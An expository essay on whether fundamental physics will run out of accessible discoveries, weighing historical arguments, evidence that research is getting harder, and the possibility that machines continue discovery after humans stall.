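# Whether physics will run out of accessible discoveries, and the limits of human understanding

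## The question and its three possible answers

Fundamental physics is the search for the basic laws and constituents of nature. Most physicists instead work out what known laws imply for stars, crystals or flowing water. Most of that work would remain even if the set of laws were complete. Physicists have had the equation that governs the electron since the late 1920s, but Stephen Hawking (1994) pointed out in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* that they have solved it only for hydrogen, the simplest atom.

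Two theories account for nearly everything that experiments in fundamental physics have measured. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. The Standard Model, which dates from the 1970s, is a quantum theory of the known elementary particles and of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. Large gaps remain, including the lack of a tested quantum theory of gravity. Gravity's quantum effects should become strong only near the Planck scale, an energy of about 10^19 GeV, which is roughly a million billion times what the largest collider can reach. Physicists also don't know what makes up dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together.

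New results in this field seem to cost more effort than old ones did. One can set out the worry about where that leads as an argument in four steps:

1. Discoveries in fundamental physics get harder. Each tends to take more people, money, time or thought than the one before.
2. Human ability is roughly fixed.
3. So at some point people face a discovery that they cannot make.
4. At that point either accessible physics has run out, or non-human discoverers go on, or inquiry has met a comprehension ceiling.

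The support for the second step is biological. The cosmologist Martin Rees observes in *What are the limits of human understanding* that human brains have changed little since our ancestors lived on the African savanna. The whole argument is a reconstruction from parts up to 150 years old, and no single author seems to have put it in this form.

### What the three outcomes mean

Accessible physics consists of the truths about nature that some feasible combination of experiment, calculation and reasoning could establish, whether or not humans do the reasoning. If "accessible" meant accessible to people, a truth too hard for any human brain would count as inaccessible, and reaching the limits of human understanding would be one way for physics to run out of accessible discoveries.

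Exhausted physics is the outcome in which no accessible discoveries remain. *Theories of Everything* (2012) likens physics, on this view, to the exploration of the globe. But physics could run out in this sense while important laws remained unknown. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter, running for the lifetime of the universe, would not catch one graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. A collider that reached the energies where quantum gravity matters would be as big as the Milky Way. If identifying the right theory of quantum gravity requires such experiments, that theory is inaccessible to people and to anything else.

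In the outcome with non-human discoverers, machines or other minds keep making discoveries after people no longer can. A comprehension ceiling is a level of difficulty beyond which people cannot understand a result. Inquiry either stops there or continues without them.

| Outcome | Is accessible physics left? | Who keeps discovering? | Can people understand what is left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted physics | No | Nobody | The question does not arise |
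| Non-human discoverers | Yes | Machines or other minds | Perhaps |
| Comprehension ceiling | Yes | Machines, other minds or nobody | No |

The outcomes overlap. Rees thinks that some fundamental truths may be too complex for unaided human brains and that intelligent machines might get further, which would combine a human ceiling with non-human discovery. Machines could also overtake people without any such ceiling, by being faster and cheaper, while physicists still fully understood each result afterward. Exhaustion might then come last, after machines had continued making discoveries for a century or two. Machines may also have a ceiling of their own. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, the science writer John Horgan expects superintelligent machines to be as baffled by their own existence as we are by ours.

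### Where the argument leaks

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Suppose that each discovery takes twice the effort of the one before, starting from one unit, and that physicists supply a constant *E* units a year. The first *N* discoveries together take 2^*N* − 1 units, so after *t* years physicists have made about log₂(*Et*) of them. That number grows without bound, though slowly. At one unit a year, the first ten discoveries take about a thousand years and the first twenty about a million. Rising effort by itself therefore produces a soft limit, meaning that progress gets steadily harder. A hard limit, past which no progress is possible, needs the further premise that some discovery requires more than people can supply at all, such as an idea no brain can form or an experiment no economy could pay for.

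Hossenfelder describes one way a slowdown could become a stop. A society may have to solve certain problems in time to remain able to do research. If it solves one of them too late, people will never solve some problems that they could otherwise have solved.

The three outcomes exhaust the possibilities only if difficulty keeps rising past a hard human limit and somebody keeps trying. Difficulty may instead level off, if a new instrument or concept makes the next batch of discoveries easier. Hossenfelder allows that evolution or deliberate design could improve the human brain, though she thinks it far from clear that such improvement could go on without limit. People may also give up. She notes that progress does become impossible if nobody pursues it, and that a mistaken belief in its impossibility would be one reason for not pursuing it.

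### Where the pieces come from

The oldest piece, *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, claims that some ignorance is permanent. The physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond delivered it as an address to German scientists and physicians in 1872. He began with a mind imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows every force and the position of every particle at one instant and calculates the whole past and future from them. Du Bois-Reymond argued that even this mind would not know what matter and force are, or how moving atoms give rise to sensation. He reasoned that a mechanical cause passes entirely into its mechanical effect, with the total energy unchanged, so a complete account of the atoms in a brain contains only motion and nothing that would explain a feeling. He held that if someone put every atom of Julius Caesar back in place as he stood at the Rubicon, this would restore Caesar's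 ambitions and memories too, but whoever had arranged the atoms still would not understand how they produced a thought. He concluded that a scientist may say *ignoramus*, "we do not know", of ordinary unsolved problems, but must say *ignorabimus*, "we will not know", of the nature of matter and force and the origin of sensation.

If du Bois-Reymond was right, the answers lie outside accessible physics altogether, and neither a bigger brain nor a machine could reach them. This limit is therefore not a comprehension ceiling in the sense above. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky later made a different claim, that human minds in particular cannot grasp some truths.

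David Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, argued that every definite mathematical problem must have an exact settlement, which may be a proof that no solution exists. He admitted that this principle was a conviction that nobody had proved. He saw a parallel in physics, where long failure to build a perpetual motion machine led people to ask what must be true of nature if such a machine is impossible, and so to arrive at the conservation of energy. By 1930 he was extending the principle to natural science as well, with the slogan "We must know, We will know", as translated by Smith (2014) in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*.

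Smith recounts that the young logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem the day before Hilbert's speech, at another meeting in the same city. The theorem is that in any consistent system with finitely specified axioms and rules that is strong enough to contain arithmetic, some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted. This result wrecked Hilbert's plan for the foundations of mathematics. It did not vindicate du Bois-Reymond, because a stronger system may settle what a weaker one leaves open, and because the theorem is about formal proof, not matter or minds.

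For natural science, Hilbert relied on history. The University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert* retells his story of the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared that science would never discover the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. Scientists later discovered it. The story is good evidence that people are bad at identifying unreachable truths, but much weaker evidence that there are none, because there can be no such story about a truth that people never reach.

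In *How Will Physics End?*, a passage published in 1965, Richard Feynman doubted that physicists would go on finding new laws for, say, a thousand years. He described two possible endings, neither involving machines. People might come to know all the laws, so that calculated consequences always agreed with experiment. Or experiments might get steadily harder and more expensive. Physicists would then explain 99.9 percent of phenomena but always find another that disagreed, and the work would become slower and less interesting. The first ending is exhausted physics, one of the three outcomes. The second is a soft limit and fits none of them unless boredom finally stops the work.

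Hawking's inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1980 raised the possibility that physicists would have a complete unified theory by the end of the century. He knew that such hopes had failed before, and recalled that Max Born had told visitors to Göttingen in the late 1920s that physics would be over in six months. He also considered two alternatives to a final theory: an endless sequence of theories, each reaching further than the last, or a point beyond which observations are arbitrary and no theory describes them. He thought an endless sequence unlikely because gravity should put a stop to new layers of structure at the Planck scale.

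The century ended without the theory, and by 2002 Hawking himself had doubts. *Hawking on "Gödel and the End of Physics"* (Gonzalo) summarizes a lecture in which Hawking concluded that a finite number of statements might not be enough to formulate a theory of the universe. The closing remark of his 1980 lecture has held up better. He said that if computers kept developing at their recent rate, they might take over theoretical physics altogether, and the end might be in sight for theoretical physicists "if not for theoretical physics". *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, November 2026) reports that AI can now do well-defined calculations that take leading theorists about a day, but that nobody can yet tell how soon it will be much use for the field's least well-defined questions.

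John Barrow's 2006 lecture *Impossibility* sorts the obstacles into four kinds. Practical limits come from cost, time and energy. Cognitive limits come from a mismatch between reality and brains that evolved for other purposes. Physicists, for example, find it very hard to think of the world except in terms of local causes and effects. Intrinsic limits come from logic, from computation and from successful theories that imply bounds on their own predictions, as quantum mechanics does with the uncertainty principle. Cosmological limits arise where physics itself prevents anyone from answering a question about the universe. Rees gives an example: light from beyond a certain distance cannot have reached us, so we can see only a finite number of galaxies, however good the telescope.

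Barrow's example of a computational limit is a children's puzzle with nine square cards, each showing four half-monkeys that the player must match to their other halves. The cards allow 9! × 4^9 arrangements, or 95,126,814,720, and a fast computer can try them all. With 25 cards, checking a million arrangements a second would take more than 500 trillion trillion years, so only a cleverer method would help.

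Only the cognitive limits among Barrow's four kinds are specific to humans. A machine might escape those and push back some of the practical ones, but it would face the same horizon and theorems. How much non-human discoverers could add therefore depends on which kind of limit people reach first.

Rees came nearest to the three-way split in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an essay available from Confluence. He gives two reasons why science may stop. The optimistic one is that scientists finish an area, such as atomic physics, and have no more to say about it. The worrying one is that they reach the limits of what human brains can grasp, with some concepts crucial to physical reality as far beyond us as Darwinism is beyond a monkey. He adds that some insights may have to wait for a post-human intelligence. These are the three outcomes, but Rees does not derive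 them from rising difficulty or suggest that they exhaust the possibilities. He calls the limit on understanding a hunch and does not think it is close. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, an essay against the belief in its title, Rees (2014) grants that most fields have a long way to go first.

### Why a stall does not reveal its cause

Quanta Magazine's *Contemplating the End of Physics* (2020) describes a "desert scenario" for fundamental physics that worries some people, in which no new particles turn up for many decades, if ever. Recent searches fit this scenario. In 2024, the team behind ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, reported on an algorithm that learned what ordinary collisions look like and flagged unusual ones. Malone (2026), in *AI’s black box problem*, notes that the search found no significant departure from the Standard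 Model.

The empty result from ATLAS is what we would expect under any of three possibilities. There may be no new particles within the reach of any feasible machine. There may be some just above the energies that the Large Hadron Collider can reach. Or the data may already contain a sign of new physics that nobody has the concepts to recognize. An algorithm that searches for anomalies reduces the risk of missing such a sign, but people still decided what the detector measures and how to describe a collision to the algorithm.

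A comprehension ceiling is especially hard to recognize for those under it. The monkey in Rees's comparison does not know that it lacks a theory of evolution. Physicists under a ceiling would notice failed ideas, rising costs and persistent puzzles, but they would notice the same things if their field had run out of accessible truths or lacked one missing piece.

Hossenfelder turned this into a general argument. She writes that scientists doubt progress is possible for three reasons: a theorem forbids it, a calculation shows it to be impractical, or long effort has produced nothing. None of these establishes a permanent limit. A theorem applies only if its assumptions hold, and the large field of supersymmetry research grew from a loophole in a theorem about the possible symmetries of particle physics. A calculation that something is impractical also rests on a theory that may be wrong. If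 space had extra dimensions, for instance, the Large Hadron Collider might have been able to test quantum gravity. Long effort could also fail because a necessary piece of knowledge has not yet been found.

She concludes that there is always reason to hope. Her argument supports a weaker claim, that nobody can be certain of a permanent limit, though evidence can still make such a limit likely. There is also no assurance that progress will resume after a stall.

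The unsolved problems of dark matter and quantum gravity show that the known laws of physics are incomplete. If discoveries stopped today, it would not be because physicists had found everything, though it could be because they had found everything accessible.

If a machine established a new law of nature after human progress had stalled, we would know that accessible physics had not run out. If physicists then came to understand the law, their difficulty had been in finding it, not in understanding it. If they tried for decades and failed, the case for a limit on human understanding would be much stronger than any human stall could make it. We would learn far less if the machine found nothing, because there might be nothing accessible left, or the machine might share our blind spots, having learned physics from human writing and data.

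## Whether discoveries are getting harder

The first step of the argument, that each discovery tends to take more effort than the one before, is easiest to test where people can count progress in units. Physics has no such unit, so much of the evidence comes from industry. Economists who study it start from an identity that defines research productivity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

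If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity has fallen.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applies this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the paper's conclusion, dates this increase from 1971 to 2014 and gives the growth in chip density as a steady 35 percent a year. The research effort that produced 35 percent growth in 1971 would therefore have produced about 1.9 percent in 2014. On average, research productivity fell by just under 7 percent a year (ln 18 / 43 ≈ 0.067).

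Farming shows a similar pattern. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research aimed at raising them grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop. Across the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 20 since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so productivity growth per unit of research effort has fallen by more than a factor of 20.

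### The choice of yardstick

These figures treat every doubling as the same amount of progress. In *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, DeLong (2017) found it odd to use exponential growth as the baseline. He counted 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. He did not find it surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes many more people than the first doubling did.

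For chips, whether research productivity fell or rose depends on the unit. If density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, the growth rate per researcher fell by a factor of 18. But at that pace, density rose about three-million-fold, and so did the number of transistors that each year's work added to a chip. Each researcher in 2014 therefore added more than 150,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971.

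The blog Slate Star Codex defends comparing percentages with a head count, arguing that a discovery in this field typically changes transistor size by some percentage. That seems reasonable for chips, where a better way of etching silicon improves whatever density engineers have already reached.

The objection is weaker than it first appears when applied to the whole economy. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity in the United States, the part of output that labor and capital do not account for, fits a model in which it grows by a similar amount each year rather than a similar percentage. If so, economists were wrong to expect exponential growth. But if the yearly addition stayed roughly constant while research effort rose twentyfold, the addition per researcher still fell by a factor of about 20.

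A separate complication is crowding. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out the equation that economists commonly use:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort and θ is a constant. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If the exponent λ is below 1, people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so output per researcher falls as more people join, even if ideas are no harder to find. If λ were one half, for example, 18 times as many researchers would produce only about 4.2 times the growth at a given level of technology. Duplication would then account for half of the fall in chip research productivity on a logarithmic scale, and harder ideas for the other half.

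If λ is 1, meaning there is no crowding, then based on the chip figures each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Difficulty grew in that case, but much more slowly than in the earlier illustration of a soft limit, where each discovery took twice as much effort as the last.

Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth, which also depends on whether anyone buys and uses the ideas. The most direct challenge to their work, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), counts patents instead, linking US patents to census records of all private firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research and development rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent tended to get about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 percent more by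 2016.

A patent can cover something trivial, so they also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The number of these also rose relative to spending. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a study of US manufacturing, likewise finds that research has become more effective at raising productivity, though new ideas also make rivals' technology obsolete sooner.

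Neither side's evidence transfers easily to physics. Manufacturing's share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent over the period that Fort and colleagues studied, while firms in information, management and professional services came to hold two-thirds of them. New areas opened as old ones matured. An economy can keep opening new areas as long as people want new kinds of product, but fundamental physics can't replace its subject, the laws of nature. The science writer Philip Ball also points out that some transformative science, such as the discoveries of dark energy and the Higgs boson, has no evident effect on economic growth. The main lesson for physics is that a rising number of researchers with steady results doesn't by itself show that ideas are harder to find.

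### Rescher's law

Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory, remarked that every advance in science makes the next task harder. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a quantitative law for this in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, in which the number of first-rate results grows only as the logarithm of the total output of science. Output is a fair stand-in for effort here, because scientists published about two papers per author each year for most of the past century, as Clancy notes in *Science is getting harder*, a review of research on scientific progress.

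Suppose a field has 30 first-rate results after 1,000 units of effort. Under one version of Rescher's law, each further ten results require ten times as much total effort, so the field has 40 after 10,000 units and 50 after 100,000.

If total effort grows tenfold every 50 years, or about 4.7 percent a year, the field produces ten first-rate results every 50 years, and people in it may not notice a slowdown. But if yearly effort levels off once the total has reached 100,000 units, the next ten results take about 195 years and the ten after that nearly 2,000. This too is only a soft limit, but effort has to grow exponentially to keep discoveries coming at the same pace, and no population or budget can do that forever.

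Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of a series on the value of research, gives a plausible reason to expect a pattern like this, predicting logarithmic returns in any area made up of many dissimilar problems. If the difficulty of those problems is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, and people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold increase in effort brings roughly the same number of new problems within reach. If there were fewer problems beyond a certain difficulty than an even spread implies, progress would be slower than logarithmic, and if there were more, it would be faster.

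*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on publications in 19th-century physics and mathematics. The law fitted except in the early phases of each discipline, when the number of first-rate contributions grew more like the square root of output. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in output brings ten times as many first-rate results, so young fields get much better returns. The relation between effort and first-rate work also fluctuated a lot, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science advances in cycles.

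Physics and mathematics showed similar trends in these data. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so the rising price of equipment cannot fully explain the trends, at least for that century.

The test is weak because someone has to decide which results are first-rate. If a historian picks about ten great results for each generation, however many papers that generation wrote, they will find logarithmic returns in any field whose output grows exponentially, because of how they chose the results.

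### The burden of knowledge

Rescher's law describes the slowdown but doesn't explain its cause. The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). New discoveries build on old ones, so each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less of their career for original work, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. The theory predicts later first achievements, more specialization and larger teams.

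Jones looked for all three among the inventors named on US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't record ages, so he used names and addresses to match tens of thousands of inventors to birth dates in public records. He measured specialization by how often inventors changed technical fields between consecutive patents. Over the period, inventors' age at their first patent rose by more than half a year per decade, they switched fields less often, and the number of inventors per patent increased. Teams were also larger and inventors more specialized in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge. But age at first patent hardly differed between fields, which Jones attributed to people in deep fields narrowing their expertise instead of studying for longer.

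Scientists are also making their major discoveries later in life. Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied the ages at which Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work. Physicists now do theirs at an average age of 48 (Kellogg School of Management, 2011). By 2000, only 19 percent of great achievements in physics came from people aged 40 or under, and almost none from people under 30.

Another possible cause of later achievement is a shortage of grants for young researchers. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* reports that 18 percent of holders of the main grant US biomedical researchers use to set up their own laboratories were 35 or younger in 1983, but only 3 percent were in 2010. A young researcher without a grant may know enough to make a discovery but lack the means. Jones's findings on specialization are harder to explain this way, since a shortage of early grants gives researchers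 no reason to stay within a narrower field.

The burden can also fall. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he produced the first full version of quantum mechanics in 1925, and Paul Dirac was 25 when he published his equation for the electron in 1928. Much of what older physicists knew about the atom was little use in the new theory, so young physicists were at less of a disadvantage. Clancy notes that new knowledge adds to the burden only to the extent that it doesn't make old knowledge obsolete. The next revolution in physics might therefore make the discoveries that follow it easier, though someone who has mastered the present theories would probably still have to start it.

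### Physicists' own judgments and the Nobel Prize

The most direct evidence about physics comes from a survey in which Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, showed physicists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which contributed more to scientific understanding. A pair might be the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, which reprints part of their article, reports that the survey covered 93 physicists from leading departments and 1,370 pairs. For each decade, Collison and Nielsen then estimated how often physicists would rate a discovery from that decade as more important than one from another decade.

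In physics, discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s ranked highest, and Clancy reads the results as showing a broad decline since then. In chemistry and in physiology or medicine, discoveries from the second half of the 20th century ranked above those from the first half, with no clear trend within the second half.

Clancy thinks even a flat line would be evidence that discoveries are getting harder. The number of scientists grew greatly after 1950, so the Nobel committees had many more discoveries to choose from, and the best of a larger pool should be better.

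There are several reasons for caution:

- Few physicists replied. The Wolf Report, a personal blog with a low opinion of the survey, puts the number asked at 1,000, which would make the response rate about 9 percent.
- Old discoveries have had longer to prove their worth. Physicists have had since 1932 to find uses for the neutron, and students meet it early.
- Importance and difficulty are different things. Quantum mechanics may have been both more important than anything since and easier to find, but the survey asked only about importance.
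- The Nobel Prize covers all of physics. A decade in which the committee preferred lasers to particles may score badly for reasons unrelated to the search for basic laws.

The survey stopped at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the physics prize by 2018. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), another extract from the article, includes the authors' view that this scarcity is itself suggestive. It was weaker evidence than it looked, because some discoveries made since 1990 had yet to receive their prizes. In 2019 the committee honored the 1995 discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star, and in 2020 it honored observations since the 1990s of the massive object at the center of the Milky Way.

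*The Nobel Prize delay* (Santo Fortunato and co-authors, 2014) compared the year of each discovery with the year of its prize and found that the wait had grown in every science it examined, and fastest in physics.

| Wait for the physics prize | Before 1940 | After 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years after the discovery | about 11% of prizes | about 60% of prizes |

Before 1940, about 61 percent of Nobel Prizes in physics came within ten years of the discovery. Fortunato suggested that science was "running out of fundamental discoveries", according to Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*. In this interpretation, the committee now honors older work because it finds less recent work worth honoring.

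The wait may instead be getting longer because physics has a growing backlog of work that deserves the prize, a possibility Clancy considers. Suppose physicists make three worthy discoveries every two years and the committee honors one a year, in order. After 60 years, physicists have made 90 discoveries and the committee has honored 60, so the latest prize goes to a discovery made 20 years earlier. The wait keeps growing even though the rate of discovery stays the same.

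But Clancy doubts that the committees work through the backlog in order. They still give about half of their prizes for work from the previous 20 years, and Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the 2020 chemistry prize for a gene-editing method less than a decade old. The backlog also doesn't explain why physicists rated the discoveries of the 1970s and 1980s below those of the golden age.

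A third cause of delay is the time it takes to confirm a theory. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their ideas about the origin of particle mass in 1964 and received the prize in 2013, a year after experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found the predicted particle. Testing had become harder in this case, but that is no evidence that theorists had run out of ideas.

More recent figures also make physics look less exceptional. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reports that chemistry now has the longest wait, an average of 30 years over the past decade. Few people think chemistry is running out of fundamental discoveries faster than physics, so the growing wait alone is poor evidence that a field is running out of them. The survey is better evidence, despite its small sample.

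### The dispute over disruptive papers

Nobel Prizes cover a tiny share of research. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied a much larger share in a 2023 paper in *Nature*, using about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported that both had become steadily less "disruptive", meaning less likely to replace the work they built on.

Their measure, the CD index, relies on what later authors cite. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it and ignore its sources. If it adds to an existing line of work, they should cite both. To calculate the index over five years, one takes all papers published in the five years after the paper in question and counts three groups:

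- *F*, those that cite the paper but none of its references
- *B*, those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- *R*, those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

The index is (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*), which ranges from −1 to 1. With *F* = 6, *B* = 2 and *R* = 8, it is 4/16, or 0.25. A paper with no references has *B* = 0 and *R* = 0, so one later citation is enough to give it the maximum score of 1.

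Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that papers recorded as having no references produced the whole decline in measured disruptiveness for science. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the original graphs, though the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues excluded these papers, the decline almost disappeared for science and shrank considerably for patents. They then checked 100 papers that their own database listed as having no references and found that 93 did have them. On their account, the average score fell because early records are missing many references and later records are more complete.

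They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received. The average index fell over time in the shuffled data too, which suggested that a change in the number of references was enough to produce the decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that Holst and colleagues had mostly shown faults in a different database from the one used in the original study. The share of papers without references was three times as high in that database, partly because it included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in the original database, which had the references for 45 of them. The original study had excluded the other three.

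Some genuine papers have no references, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that drew attention to quantum entanglement. A rule that drops every paper with a score of 1 would remove this one.

When Park and colleagues applied the critics' own statistical correction to the original data, the index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. An average paper scores 0.040 and a Nobel-winning paper 0.131. Among papers with references, the average paper fell by about 15.5 percentile points over the same period. Park and colleagues also argued that shuffling the data preserves one part of the index, *R*, so a similar decline in the shuffled data proves little. With *R* left out of the index, the decline appeared only in the real data.

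The reply makes a good case that some decline is real, but it does not show that the index measures the difficulty of discovery. If researchers start citing more old papers, so that *R* in the example rises from 8 to 24, the index drops from 0.25 to 0.125 even though the paper has replaced its predecessors as much as before. Changes in citation habits are unlikely to explain the whole decline, since Park and colleagues tried to correct for them and point to studies that found a decline without using citations.

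Disruptiveness is also hard to interpret in fundamental physics because a very important discovery can strengthen the theories it builds on. The experimenters who confirmed the Higgs boson completed the Standard Model, and anyone writing about their result has good reason to cite the older theory too. A field whose theories are largely correct should produce many such discoveries and few disruptive ones. Falling disruptiveness in physics could therefore mean that accessible discoveries are running out, or that the field is in a long stretch between revolutions.

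Measures that don't depend on disruption mostly show the same trend. Clancy describes work by Staša Milojević, who extracted topics from the titles of papers and counted how many different ones appeared in every 10,000. The number rose for most of the 20th century, leveled off some time after the 1970s and then began to fall slightly. The share of citations going to recent work has also fallen, though Clancy allows that an aging workforce may simply cite the papers it grew up with.

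### Why effort rises, and which causes matter

The combined evidence makes it likely that important discoveries in physics take more effort than they did a century ago, though no study has measured the increase for fundamental physics alone. The implications for the argument depend on why the effort has increased, and there are three main possible causes.

**Researchers make the easy discoveries first.** Those that remain are harder for any discoverer, human or not. This is the cause of growing difficulty that could leave physics with no accessible discoveries. Particle physics is the clearest example, since reaching higher energies has required ever larger colliders.

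**Each generation has more to learn.** This burden is particular to people, because every physicist starts from nothing and has only one career. It could become a hard limit for individuals if learning what they need took a whole working life. The patent data suggest that such a limit is distant. If the age at which people begin original work rose by half a year per decade, it would take 600 years to go from 30 to 60. Even then, physicists might divide the learning among themselves. Having too much to learn is also different from reaching a comprehension ceiling, since each piece may be easy to understand.

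**Institutions have become worse at supporting discovery.** Ball lists several complaints: young researchers have little incentive to take risks, they split their work into ever smaller papers, funding panels prefer safe proposals, and administration takes time from research. If this were the main cause, the rise in effort would not be evidence about nature or the human mind, and reforms could reverse it.

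Differences between fields help separate these causes. Physics, chemistry and medicine have broadly similar universities, journals and funding panels, yet physicists' ratings of discoveries in their field fell while ratings in the other two did not. Park and colleagues also cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI and fetal surgery. Both findings fit the view that returns decline as a field matures, and bad institutions alone can't easily explain them. But the findings do not distinguish the depletion of easy finds from the burden of knowledge, because a mature field has both fewer easy problems and more to learn.

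AI might make it possible to tell them apart, but the data above end before AI did much research. The chip figures stop in 2014, the main series on disruption in 2010, and the patent records of Fort and colleagues in 2021. Discussion of AI's effect on these trends has so far been mostly conjecture. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, large numbers of artificial researchers are just what the economy needs, whereas if Fort and colleagues are right, the main obstacle is elsewhere.

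In physics the effect would depend on which cause dominates. If the easy finds are gone and Rescher's law holds, a thousandfold increase in total effort would raise the number of first-rate results in the earlier example from 50 to 80. That is a large gain, but repeating it would take another thousandfold increase. If the main obstacle is how much each person has to learn, machines could do considerably better, because engineers can copy a trained system in minutes, while each new physicist takes about as long to train as the last.

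## What it would mean for physics to run out

Physics could lose its easy discoveries long before it was finished. People who predict that it will run out may be making any of three claims:

- The laws are complete: physicists know all the basic laws of nature.
- The remaining laws are hidden: some basic laws are still unknown, but no feasible experiment can reveal them.
- The consequences are spent: physicists have worked out everything worth knowing that follows from the laws they have.

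Each can be true without the other two. A beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and then spend a lifetime finding out what follows from them, so knowing all the laws of physics would not mean knowing all their consequences. If some force acted only at the Planck scale, its law could stay hidden while physicists still had plenty to learn about ordinary matter. And people who knew only the law of the lever might work out everything that levers can do, yet still be able to discover electricity by rubbing amber with wool.

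Fundamental physics will run out if physicists have found all the basic laws or cannot discover the rest. Physics as a whole will run out only if they have also exhausted the consequences of those laws, which seems a remote prospect. A full description of 300 interacting electron spins can require 2^300 numbers, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can simply list what the known laws imply, and experiments keep producing surprises. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, in a ceramic at an unexpectedly high temperature. Decades later theorists were still arguing about the cause, though hardly any doubted which basic laws the electrons obey.

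Some physicists prefer this kind of work to the search for new laws. 4gravitons' blog post *In Defense of Lord Kelvin, Michelson, and the Physics of Decimals* (2016) argues that most of the big mysteries call for better calculation or measurement with rules physicists already have. 4gravitons would rather understand the full consequences of quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model, than learn the answer to quantum gravity.

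### How a law can leave almost no trace

Quantum field theory gives a definite reason to expect hidden laws. Suppose producing an unknown heavy particle takes an energy Λ. A collision at a lower energy *E* cannot create the particle, but the particle still affects the collision slightly through quantum fluctuations. This effect shrinks as a power of *E*/Λ, and for most processes the leading correction is about (*E*/Λ)².

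At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), *E* is roughly 10 TeV, or 10^4 GeV. In some theories, the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces merge at about 10^16 GeV. With that value for Λ, the ratio *E*/Λ is 10^-12 and the correction is about 10^-24. The statistical error in a count of *N* events is about 1/√*N* of the total, so experimenters would need about 10^48 collisions to detect a change that small. Fewer than 10^17 have taken place in each of the LHC's main experiments.

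The same reasoning supports a limited claim that the laws are complete. The physicist Sean Carroll, quoted on the personal blog Nintil, argues that no undiscovered particle or force can matter to everyday life. Physicists using an effective field theory, one that applies only below a certain energy, know roughly where it should stop working, which Newton could not know about his theory of gravity. In MIT Physics' *Have We Come to the End of Physics?*, Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, similarly thinks that the Standard Model has complete equations for ordinary matter under ordinary conditions, and that physicists knew the principles behind today's technology by the 1950s.

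I find no serious gap in Carroll's argument within its own domain, provided that quantum field theory is the right framework there.

 It does not cover dark matter, the inside of a black hole or the first moments of the universe.

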